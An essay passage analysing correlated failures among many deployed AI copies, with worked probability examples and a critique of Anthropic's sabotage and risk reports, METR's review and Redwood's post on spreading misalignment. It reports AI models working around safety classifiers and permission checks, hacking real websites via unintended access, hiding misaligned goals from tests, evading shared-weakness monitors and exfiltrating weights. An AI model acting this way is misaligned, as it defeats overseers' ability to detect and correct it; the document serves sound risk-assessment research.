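A copula is a formula that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Unlike the Gaussian model, the Clayton copula keeps a strong dependence among rare failures, but it still predicted only half the observed rate. Chen's explanation is that some problems cause every model to fail, as in a shock model, and that results for pairs do not show how many such problems there are. The Gaussian model's error supports this because it grew with the size of the group. The model was accurate for two models by construction, but its prediction for all 67 was too low by a factor of about 2.5.

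Chen also describes a mistake that would have greatly exaggerated the result. The γ in a Gaussian model is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than ρ, the correlation between pass/fail outcomes. An earlier version of the analysis used ρ instead and concluded that the Gaussian prediction was too low by a factor of 32. An assessor who uses ρ in a formula that requires γ would make the same mistake and underestimate the risk.

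With only 17 events, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the observed rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and Chen puts the factor of 2.5 between 1.7 and 3.4. Chen also acknowledges that automatic grading can mark correct answers wrong, and a mistake in the answer key would count as a failure by all 67 models. But a similar excess appeared on harder mathematics problems and on programming problems, where all 18 models tested failed on the same 5 of 63.

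For every multiple-choice science question, at least one model chose the correct answer. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that no tested model answered correctly. If many models choose from a list, at least one will often guess correctly, so part of the apparent independence came from the format. Multiple-choice tests could therefore lead an assessor to miss dependence among agents that have to decide what to do without a list of options.

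These were different models making ordinary mistakes, so 5.2% is not an estimate for a fleet of copies or for harmful choices, but the result is relevant to the choice of formula. Turkmen and colleagues found that a Gaussian model fits the errors of groups of language models well. Chen found that it fits pairs but not the extreme case of a large group, which matters most when assessing catastrophic risk.

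### Why more data may not help

Analysts often use the bootstrap to express uncertainty about a fitted formula. They repeatedly resample the data, refit the formula each time, and report a range that covers most of the answers. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that if the formula has the wrong shape and its answer is too optimistic, a bootstrap bound becomes almost certain to miss the true value as the data accumulate.

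The range shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, while the error from assuming the wrong shape stays the same. The range may therefore include the truth by luck when the sample is small, but it narrows around the wrong answer as the sample grows.

In the paper's example, three agents each succeed 60% of the time, and any two both succeed 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian model with these figures implies that all three succeed 39.2% of the time. Another pattern of dependence has the same figures for single agents and pairs, so no test on single agents and pairs can distinguish it from the Gaussian model, but under it all three succeed only 33.0% of the time.

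The researchers generated data from both patterns and calculated a lower bound that should be correct 95% of the time.

| Missions in the data | Bound correct, if the Gaussian model is right | Bound correct, if the other pattern is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The problem is worse for an AI fleet than for three agents, because we can infer much less from pairs about 10,000 copies than about three. A developer might collect millions of records of minor failures, fit a smooth model to them, and report a very narrow range for the chance that thousands of copies fail. The range would be narrow because there were so many records, even if the model had the wrong shape.

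### Bounds that assume nothing

An assessor can avoid choosing a formula by asking what every possible pattern of dependence allows. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, named after the mathematicians Maurice Fréchet and Wassily Hoeffding, answer this for components with known success rates. If N copies each succeed with probability s, the chance that all of them succeed lies between

max(0, 1 − N(1 − s)) and s.

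If each copy has probability s of not failing, the probability that no copy fails is highest, at s, when the copies always fail together. It is lowest when no two copies ever fail together, because the failures are then spread over as many occasions as possible. Both extremes are possible, so narrowing these bounds requires knowing more about how the copies depend on one another.

The bounds are often too wide to use. For four components that each succeed 75% of the time, the chance that all succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 75%. The lower bound is 0 for any fleet whose expected number of failures is at least one, such as 10,000 copies that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing.

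*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* narrows the range by also measuring how often groups of components succeed together. A computer then searches every dependence pattern consistent with the measurements, allowing for sampling error, and reports the worst case. In one set of 717 missions, all four copies of a model succeeded 53% of the time. Using the results for single copies and pairs, the method could guarantee a rate of only 24.6%. Adding groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%. In the experiment with three agents, this kind of guarantee was correct in all 1,600 trials.

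The method suits small teams that fail often. If no copy has yet committed a particular harmful act, there are no joint failures to measure, so the search would return bounds close to the original ones.

### An estimate for 10,000 copies

A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 copies runs for a year in one deployment group. Each copy has a 1 in a million chance of a harmful slip during the year. The assessor's credence that the model has a harmful disposition is 0.5%. If it does, there is a 10% chance that a shared event triggers the disposition, in which case each copy has a 30% chance of acting on it. For now, the copies have no contact with each other.

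The average failure rate per copy is

0.000001 + 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.000151,

or about 1.5 in 10,000, which gives 1.5 expected failures. Nearly all of this comes from the disposition rather than from slips.

If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000151)^10,000, or 78%. The chance of 1,000 failures is too small to matter.

In the layered model, there is a 0.05% chance (0.005 × 0.1) that the AI model has the disposition and the event occurs. If so, about 3,000 of the 10,000 copies act, with a standard deviation of 46. Otherwise, only slips can cause failures, and the chance of at least one among the 10,000 copies is about 1%.

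| Number of failures in the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.96% |
| 1 | 0.99% |
| 2 to 9 | 0.005% |
| About 3,000 | 0.05% |

The chance of at least one failure is about 1%, compared with 78% under independence, and the chance of 1,000 or more failures is 0.05%. The expected number of failures, 1.5, is correct, but there is about a 99% chance of none.

In this fleet, ρ is about 0.30. An analyst who knew ρ and the average failure rate exactly could fit each of the standard formulas to them.

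| Model (same average, and ρ = 0.30 except under independence) | At least 1 failure | 100 or more | 1,000 or more | 5,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 78% | Practically nil | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| Beta-binomial | 0.3% | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| One-factor Gaussian | 1% | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| Shock that hits every copy | 65% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
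| Layered | 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | Practically nil |

The smooth formulas do fairly well at 1,000 failures, but they wrongly give some probability to outcomes that the layered model excludes, such as 200 or 6,000 failures. The shock model has the same average and pairwise correlation (ρ) as the layered model, but its chance of at least one failure is 65 times as high, and its chance of 1,000 failures is about a tenth as high. If only the average and ρ are known, and any pattern of dependence is allowed, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.05% to 100%, and the chance of 1,000 or more could be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.12%.

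The smooth formulas also used a ρ of 0.30 taken from the layered model rather than from data, an advantage no real analyst would have.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected failures | At least 1 | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Slip rate of 1 in 10 million | 1.5 | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Slip rate of 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 | 9.6% | 0.05% |
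| 3% chance of the event | 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.015% |
| 30% chance of the event | 4.5 | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| 3% of copies act | 0.2 | 1.0% | Practically nil |
| 90% of copies act | 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% credence in the disposition | 0.04 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 10% credence in the disposition | 30 | 2.0% | 1% |

The slip rate largely determines the chance of at least one failure but does not affect the chance of 1,000 or more. The share of copies that act matters mainly when it crosses 10%, because 10% of 10,000 copies is 1,000 failures.

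The chance of 1,000 or more failures is the credence multiplied by the chance of the event, so doubling either one doubles it. The credence matters more because it could be wrong by a much larger factor. The developer can look up how often updates, outages and major news have reached its copies, and the chance of the event can't exceed 100%, which is ten times the figure used here. But two careful assessors might hold credences of 0.01% and 10%, which would make their estimates of the tail differ by a factor of 1,000. Clean test results would bring their estimates closer only if the tests could have revealed the disposition.

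An assessor who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally plausible should use their average, about 5%. The tail is then 0.5%, ten times the original estimate. Using the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 0.3%, would understate the risk by a factor of about 16.

Although the result depends heavily on a guessed credence in the disposition, the calculation still shows which other work is worth doing. For this fleet, reducing slips a hundredfold would not reduce the chance of 1,000 failures. Leaving the disposition out would also be a guess, since it amounts to setting the credence at zero. Perrier faces the same difficulty with extreme failures of AI components, and gives them a small probability ε, which experts would choose at first and revise as data arrive.

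Changes to the deployment could do more. Suppose the developer divides the fleet into ten groups of 1,000 copies that depend on different tools and news, so that each group has an independent 10% chance of meeting the trigger. A triggered group produces about 300 failures, so 1,000 failures would require at least four triggered groups. The chance of that is 0.006%, about an eighth of the original figure. The expected number of failures is unchanged, and the chance of at least one failure rises slightly, to 1.3%. The benefit disappears if something can trigger all the groups at once.

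Credence might not matter most if copies are in contact with one another. If each copy that slips recruits an average of 0.9 others (R = 0.9), the chance that a slip grows into 1,000 failures is about one in 10 million, which adds almost nothing to the overall risk. If R is 2, most slips would spread to about 8,000 copies. The chance of 1,000 or more failures would then be about 0.8%, nearly all of it from slips. The estimate of 0.05% therefore depends on R staying below 1, and a developer whose copies can read one another's messages needs evidence that it does.

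### What to report

No single number describes this fleet adequately. The expected number of failures is 1.5 and the chance of any failure is 1%, but neither figure shows that the fleet could have 3,000 failures in one year.

Value at risk can miss the chance that many copies fail together, and so can the usual figures for rare losses. Trout and colleagues recommend that models of AI catastrophes state the loss that a client should expect to exceed once in 100 or 250 years, as insurers do for other catastrophes. For this fleet, the 1-in-250-year figure is a single failure, while the 1-in-2,500-year figure is nearly 3,000 failures. An assessor should therefore report the distribution of failure counts, including the chance of exceeding any number that matters in practice, such as the most failures that staff could repair.

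The report should also list the assumptions for each layer and the evidence for them, and distinguish those based on measurement from those based on judgement. It should identify the model version, the deployment groups and the period covered, because a new version or tool can change several inputs at once. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* similarly makes no claim that its guarantees hold after a change of model, tasks or arrangement of agents.

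Finally, readers need to see how the result changes with the credence in a harmful disposition and with R, across the full range of values that informed people defend. For the fleet above, the report could say that the chance of 1,000 or more failures in a year is 0.05% at a credence of 0.5%, and ranges from 0.001% to 1% for credences between 0.01% and 10%, assuming that copies rarely recruit one another.

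## How do published risk assessments treat many copies?

Anthropic publishes long arguments about whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. Each argument covers a whole deployment, so it depends on a view of how the copies' behaviour is related. Anthropic expresses that view mainly through definitions and through ratings such as "low" and "very low", and readers must work out much of the relationship between copies themselves.

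### Coherent goals and occasional ones

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic defines sabotage as an AI with powerful access inside an organisation tampering, on its own initiative, with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of future models, and judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

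A model with coherent misaligned goals would pursue them across a wide range of ordinary work, adapt to each situation, and try to hide them. A model with context-dependent misalignment takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions and doesn't pursue or hide it elsewhere. Anthropic concentrates on coherent goals because a model with them might systematically resist attempts to study it.

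Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 does not have such goals: current training methods are unlikely to produce them, tests of the model found no sign of them, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic does not think any one of these reasons is enough alone. It calls its case against context-dependent misalignment somewhat weaker, because that case depends more on which scenarios it tested, and it relies on monitoring and other safeguards to deal with the remaining risk.

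As part of its evidence about training, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.5 and its predecessors were used so widely, including for important work, that signs of any coherent hidden goal would probably have surfaced. But each earlier model is only one observation of what the training process tends to produce, however many sessions it ran.

Anthropic has also tried to train misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to its normal training did not easily produce a coherent or subtle hidden goal. When researchers used heavy-handed methods to instil one, the model readily confessed it until they trained it further. An assessor could use such results to lower their credence that a model has a harmful disposition, which was the most important input in the estimate for 10,000 copies. But the experiments mostly used models much less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic assesses in its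 *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic accepts in that report that this gap significantly limits its confidence that the findings carry over.

The argument from earlier models would fail for a model whose coherent goal led it to avoid detection by doing nothing noticeable for months after release. Its copies would tend to make the same decision, so a spotless record would not distinguish this model from a harmless one. Anthropic accepts that this is possible but thinks a current model is very unlikely to behave this way without earlier failures that would serve as a warning. Hubinger's critic argued similarly, predicting a stage of clumsy, detectable deception.

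### What METR questioned

In their *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR's evaluators, who saw an unredacted copy of the report, agreed with its overall risk rating. But they were uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals from the tests. They thought it might recognise artificial scenarios, and they knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. Their confidence in the rating rested partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use exposes a model to far more situations than a test does, but this record is reassuring mainly about triggers for misbehaviour that occurred in those weeks.

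METR also pointed out that Anthropic never specifies how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before the behaviour counted as evidence of a dangerous coherent goal. METR rated this a minor issue, but it matters more for a large fleet. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions, a fleet running a million sessions a day will have ten incidents daily. Those ten might be unrelated slips or early signs of a shared goal. A developer that hasn't decided in advance how to tell the difference can easily dismiss them as unrelated slips.

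METR also commented on which copies the estimate should include. Anthropic lists the assumptions that must hold for its rating to extend to later models. METR wanted Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale in a way that gives the model more opportunity for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. Copies at another company have the same disposition, but the safeguards around them may be weaker.

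### Adding up the expected harm

Anthropic made its argument more formal in a company-wide risk report on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on 14 August 2026, and it covers the period to 15 July.

According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, which reproduces many of the definitions, Anthropic now defines misalignment as a property of a single computation that a model performs in one context. The risk is the expected total catastrophic harm from all misaligned computations, with safeguards in place.

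Anthropic could add up the expected harm from each computation without assuming they are independent, because expectation is linear. Correlation still matters, because the harm from one computation depends on what other copies do. If one copy falsifies a safety experiment, it may achieve nothing if nine others report honest results, but ten copies that falsify it in the same way could change the conclusion. thezvi accepts the definition as an accounting identity but doesn't know how anyone would calculate the sum.

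Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds: known misalignment, which it has reason to think exists; unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear over a broad range of inputs and would be expected to show up in training or testing; and unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear under conditions narrow enough that Anthropic could plausibly have missed it. The risk from each kind is the chance that it occurs, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

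| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Included in the expected harm | Low, with less confidence | Likely |

Anthropic deals separately with misalignment that someone engineers on purpose and with harm by routes outside its list of eight.

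The multiplication gives the right answer only if the last factor weights each case by its harm. Suppose misalignment occurs, and nine times in ten only a few copies act on it. They would do 1 unit of harm without safeguards, and safeguards fail to prevent 1% of that. One time in ten, a shared event makes thousands of copies act. They would do 1,000 units of harm without safeguards, and safeguards fail to prevent half of that because the human reviewers can't keep up.

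The expected harm before safeguards is about 101 units. Safeguards miss about 6% of the harm on average across the cases, and multiplying these two averages gives about 6 units. The true expected harm after safeguards is 50 units, because nearly all the harm comes from the case in which safeguards do badly. An assessor who judges safeguards mainly by how they perform on ordinary days would underestimate the risk by a factor of about eight.

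### How the categories translate into correlation

Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment differ in which inputs bring them out. In a fleet, this can become a difference in how failures are correlated.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 copies. With a pervasive disposition, every copy has a 0.1% chance of failing each day, whatever work it is doing. With a context-dependent disposition, a certain trigger reaches the whole fleet on one day in 500, and each copy has a 50% chance of failing that day. Either way, each copy fails on 0.1% of days on average.

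| | Pervasive | Context-dependent, with a shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures over 500 days | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Correlation between two copies on the same day, for an assessor who knows the disposition | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no failures on the first day | 1 in 22,000 | 99.8% |
| Typical number of failures on a day that has any | 10 | 5,000 |

The pervasive disposition would cause about ten failures on the first day, so the developer would almost certainly have evidence of it that day. With the shared trigger, there is an even chance of seeing no failures for nearly a year, and then about 5,000 would happen at once.

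If the trigger instead reached each copy at a separate time, the fleet would have about ten failures a day, as in the pervasive case. To determine the correlation, an assessor therefore needs to know how many copies encounter the context at the same time, as well as whether the failure is "context-dependent".

thezvi objects that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or its belief that it has a lot to gain. A disposition that appears whenever the model thinks it is in real use would count as context-dependent, because tests could miss it, yet it could affect most of the fleet's work. thezvi therefore doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, and suspects it might be more so.

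In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic separates the chance that the model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. For misalignment that is hard to detect in training data, Anthropic thinks the main risk comes from contexts that reliably bring out an otherwise rare harmful action and also happen to offer a good opportunity for it. It expects such contexts to be rare but possible.

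Most of the risk can come from the rare sessions in which copies attempt something harmful and have a good chance of succeeding. Suppose copies make an attempt in one session in 10,000. In 1% of sessions an attempt would have a 50% chance of success, and in the rest it would have a 0.1% chance. If attempts are independent of the chance of success, about one session in 1.7 million has a successful attempt. If all the attempts fall in the favourable 1%, one in 20,000 does, which is about 83 times as many. Multiplying the average attempt rate by the average chance of success per session would miss this difference, because both averages are the same in the two cases.

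### Words in place of numbers

From its ratings in August, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its eight routes was very low, but it reported the risk as low to allow for increased uncertainty. The caution is sensible, but readers can't tell how large the adjustment was. One reader might take "low" to mean 5% and another 0.1%. Multiplying two factors rated low would give the first reader 1 in 400 and the second 1 in a million.

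Developers could give a range of numbers, which would let readers check the multiplication and still show how uncertain the inputs are. A developer could reasonably object to exact figures because they would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Careful assessors can differ by a factor of 1,000 in the probability they assign to a harmful disposition, as in the estimate for 10,000 copies.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from February, gives a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the harm Anthropic has in mind. This figure is the size of the effect if sabotage happens. To estimate the risk, a reader also needs the probability of sabotage.

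In the February assessment, Anthropic assesses not only the risk that its own systems add, but also the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Suppose five such developers each had a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. If their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 0.5%. If a flaw in their common practices caused all the failures, the chance would be 0.1%, but all five would fail together.

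Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does give a measured rate. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task each time.

A completion is one piece of output, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in a session. If each session has 100 completions and 0.01% of completions contain an incident, about 1% of sessions contain one when incidents are spread at random, but only about 0.1% do when incidents come ten to a session. To estimate the risk from a fleet, readers would also need to know whether the incidents came from unrelated tasks over many months or mostly from one week.

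### Would repeated attempts give the disposition away?

In the August assessment, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model that takes harmful actions would probably make many attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors the model. Anthropic would then probably notice at least one and respond before serious harm was done. This is one of its main reasons for thinking that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It applies the argument to reversible harm from known or context-dependent misalignment in its internal use of the model.

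Suppose monitoring has a 30% chance of catching any one attempt, and the model makes 20 attempts. If the chances are independent, all 20 escape notice with probability 0.7^20, or 0.08%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that every attempt escapes for one shared reason, such as a fault in the monitoring system. The probability becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7^20 ≈ 10%.

| Number of attempts | All escape notice, if independent | All escape notice, with a 10% chance of a shared reason |
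|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 73% |
| 5 | 17% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 10% |
| 50 | 1 in 56 million | 10% |

The shared reason lowers the average chance of catching an attempt from 30% to 27%. Raising the detection rate in the other cases to restore the 30% average would hardly change the result for 20 attempts, because the shared reason accounts for nearly all of it. As with the reactor pumps, repetition reduces only the independent part of the risk.

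Noticing no attempts is also less reassuring when they can go undetected for a shared reason, just as a clean record is weak evidence when the tests may be unable to reveal the disposition. If a disposition with a 1% probability would already have led to 20 attempts and the developer has noticed none, the probability falls to 0.1% with a shared reason, compared with 0.0008% if detection is independent.

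In Anthropic's own evaluations, many cases of unintended internet access evidently went unnoticed for a shared reason. thezvi points out that a model had such access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that three of these cases led to the hacking of real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large review after the events at OpenAI. If each case had independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed, the probability of missing all of them would have been less than one in a million.

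The three intrusions alone would be weaker evidence, because monitoring with an independent 30% chance of catching each one would still miss all three 34% of the time.

The number of attempts is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that attempts could be concentrated when opportunities are good, because a misaligned AI might not try otherwise. If this leaves only two attempts, both escape notice 49% of the time even when detection is independent. But an AI that cares only about its current task can't wait for a better opportunity, so it might take more risks and reveal itself sooner.

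thezvi raises another problem, which is that developers already detect and tolerate some misalignment. An attempt at something worse would have to look different enough from familiar misbehaviour for staff to recognise it. An assessor should therefore use the chance that someone notices an attempt and understands what it means, which may be well below the chance that a monitor flags it.

### What catching one copy is worth

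When the conditions for Anthropic's argument do hold, a shared disposition makes it stronger. If a developer confirms that one copy acted on a harmful disposition, it learns that every copy has that disposition, whereas a company that catches one dishonest employee learns little about the others. The developer can also apply one correction to the weights of every copy.

Suppose a disposition leads to an attempt once in 10,000 sessions, and the fleet runs 100,000 sessions a day, so there are about ten attempts a day. If monitoring has an independent 30% chance of catching each one, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one on the first day. If the developer then takes a week to correct the model, about 70 more attempts happen. Without a correction, there would be about 3,650 in a year.

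This works well when failures appear early, a few at a time, and cause repairable damage. It fails if thousands of copies act at once, because the developer has no time to learn from the first failure. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 30% chance of detection. If independent attempts come one at a time and the developer stops the fleet as soon as it catches one, the chance that an attempt succeeds before one is caught is about 3%. If 1,000 copies act at the same moment, the chance that at least one succeeds ranges from 1%, if they all succeed or fail together, to nearly 100%, if their outcomes are independent.

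Early detection is also less useful against harm that people can't reverse. For such cases, which include a model copying its own weights out of the company's control, Anthropic separately argues that it would probably limit the damage before a catastrophe. thezvi finds this unconvincing and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would not be quite bad. Correcting the weights on Anthropic's servers would not change a copy running elsewhere.

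A confirmed case also has to lead to the right correction. When OpenAI erased its agents' messages in July 2026, for example, the agents were soon communicating again. Similarly, a correction that covers only the situation where someone noticed the problem may not change how the model behaves under other triggers.

### Safeguards with a common weakness

Developers use several safeguards because each can miss something. They train the model to behave well, test it before release, and monitor it in use. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the chance that all of them fail only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Otherwise, it repeats the mistake of treating copies as independent.

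Anthropic describes its sources of evidence about Mythos Preview as "often independent", but it uses the same tests to judge both whether the model would attempt harm and whether monitoring would stop it. These tests measure the model's covert capabilities, meaning its ability to undermine oversight intentionally. If they underestimate those capabilities, both judgements could be too optimistic. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

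Suppose training, testing and monitoring each fail to deal with a dangerous disposition 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the model has strong covert capabilities, in which case each safeguard fails 90% of the time. Each safeguard's average failure rate is still 10% if it fails about 5.8% of the time when the model lacks those capabilities.

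| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 4.4% |
| Three | 0.1% | 3.7% |

The third safeguard reduces the risk tenfold if the safeguards fail independently, but by only about a sixth if they share the weakness. Another safeguard that depends on the same assumption would add little. Better evidence about covert capabilities, or a safeguard that still worked if the model had them, could help much more.

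A similar dependence affects the August rating for pervasive misalignment. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if its models had severe pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. thezvi disagrees, because a developer is unlikely to have mitigated misalignment it failed to detect. An assessor therefore needs the monitors' success rate in the unusual case where training and testing have both failed, rather than their ordinary success rate.

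Using models to check models can create another shared weakness. METR describes Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but the samples were small and it relied largely on Opus 4.5 to grade the results. METR expected that models could recognise such scenarios as artificial. The monitor and the model it checked had the same weights, and the grader was their immediate predecessor, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated checkers.

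### Changes during deployment

Pre-release assessments usually treat the model's motives as fixed. But Redwood Research argues that a harmful goal could arise in a few copies during deployment and spread to others, even if the model started out largely benign. The author considers this the most plausible near-term route to consistent misalignment, though still quite unlikely with current models because they are not reliable or stealthy enough.

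Suppose a harmful goal arises in one session in a million. A test of 10,000 sessions would miss it 99% of the time, but ten million sessions after release would produce about ten cases. Suppose also that each affected copy recruits an average of R others. If R is 0.9, the ten cases become about 100, and if R is above 1 there could be far more. An assessment that considers only the model's behaviour before release leaves R out.

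Redwood's author checked documents from five developers for discussion of the risk of spread between instances. Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1, xAI's for Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 did not discuss it. Neither did Meta's report on Muse Spark, although it gave an overall assessment of the risk of losing control. Only Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview covered spread explicitly. The author largely agreed with that analysis but found no reference to it in the later sections, where Anthropic reached its overall judgement. The post recommends that Anthropic treat spread between instances as a separate route to harm and assess whether the model's motives stay stable throughout a deployment.
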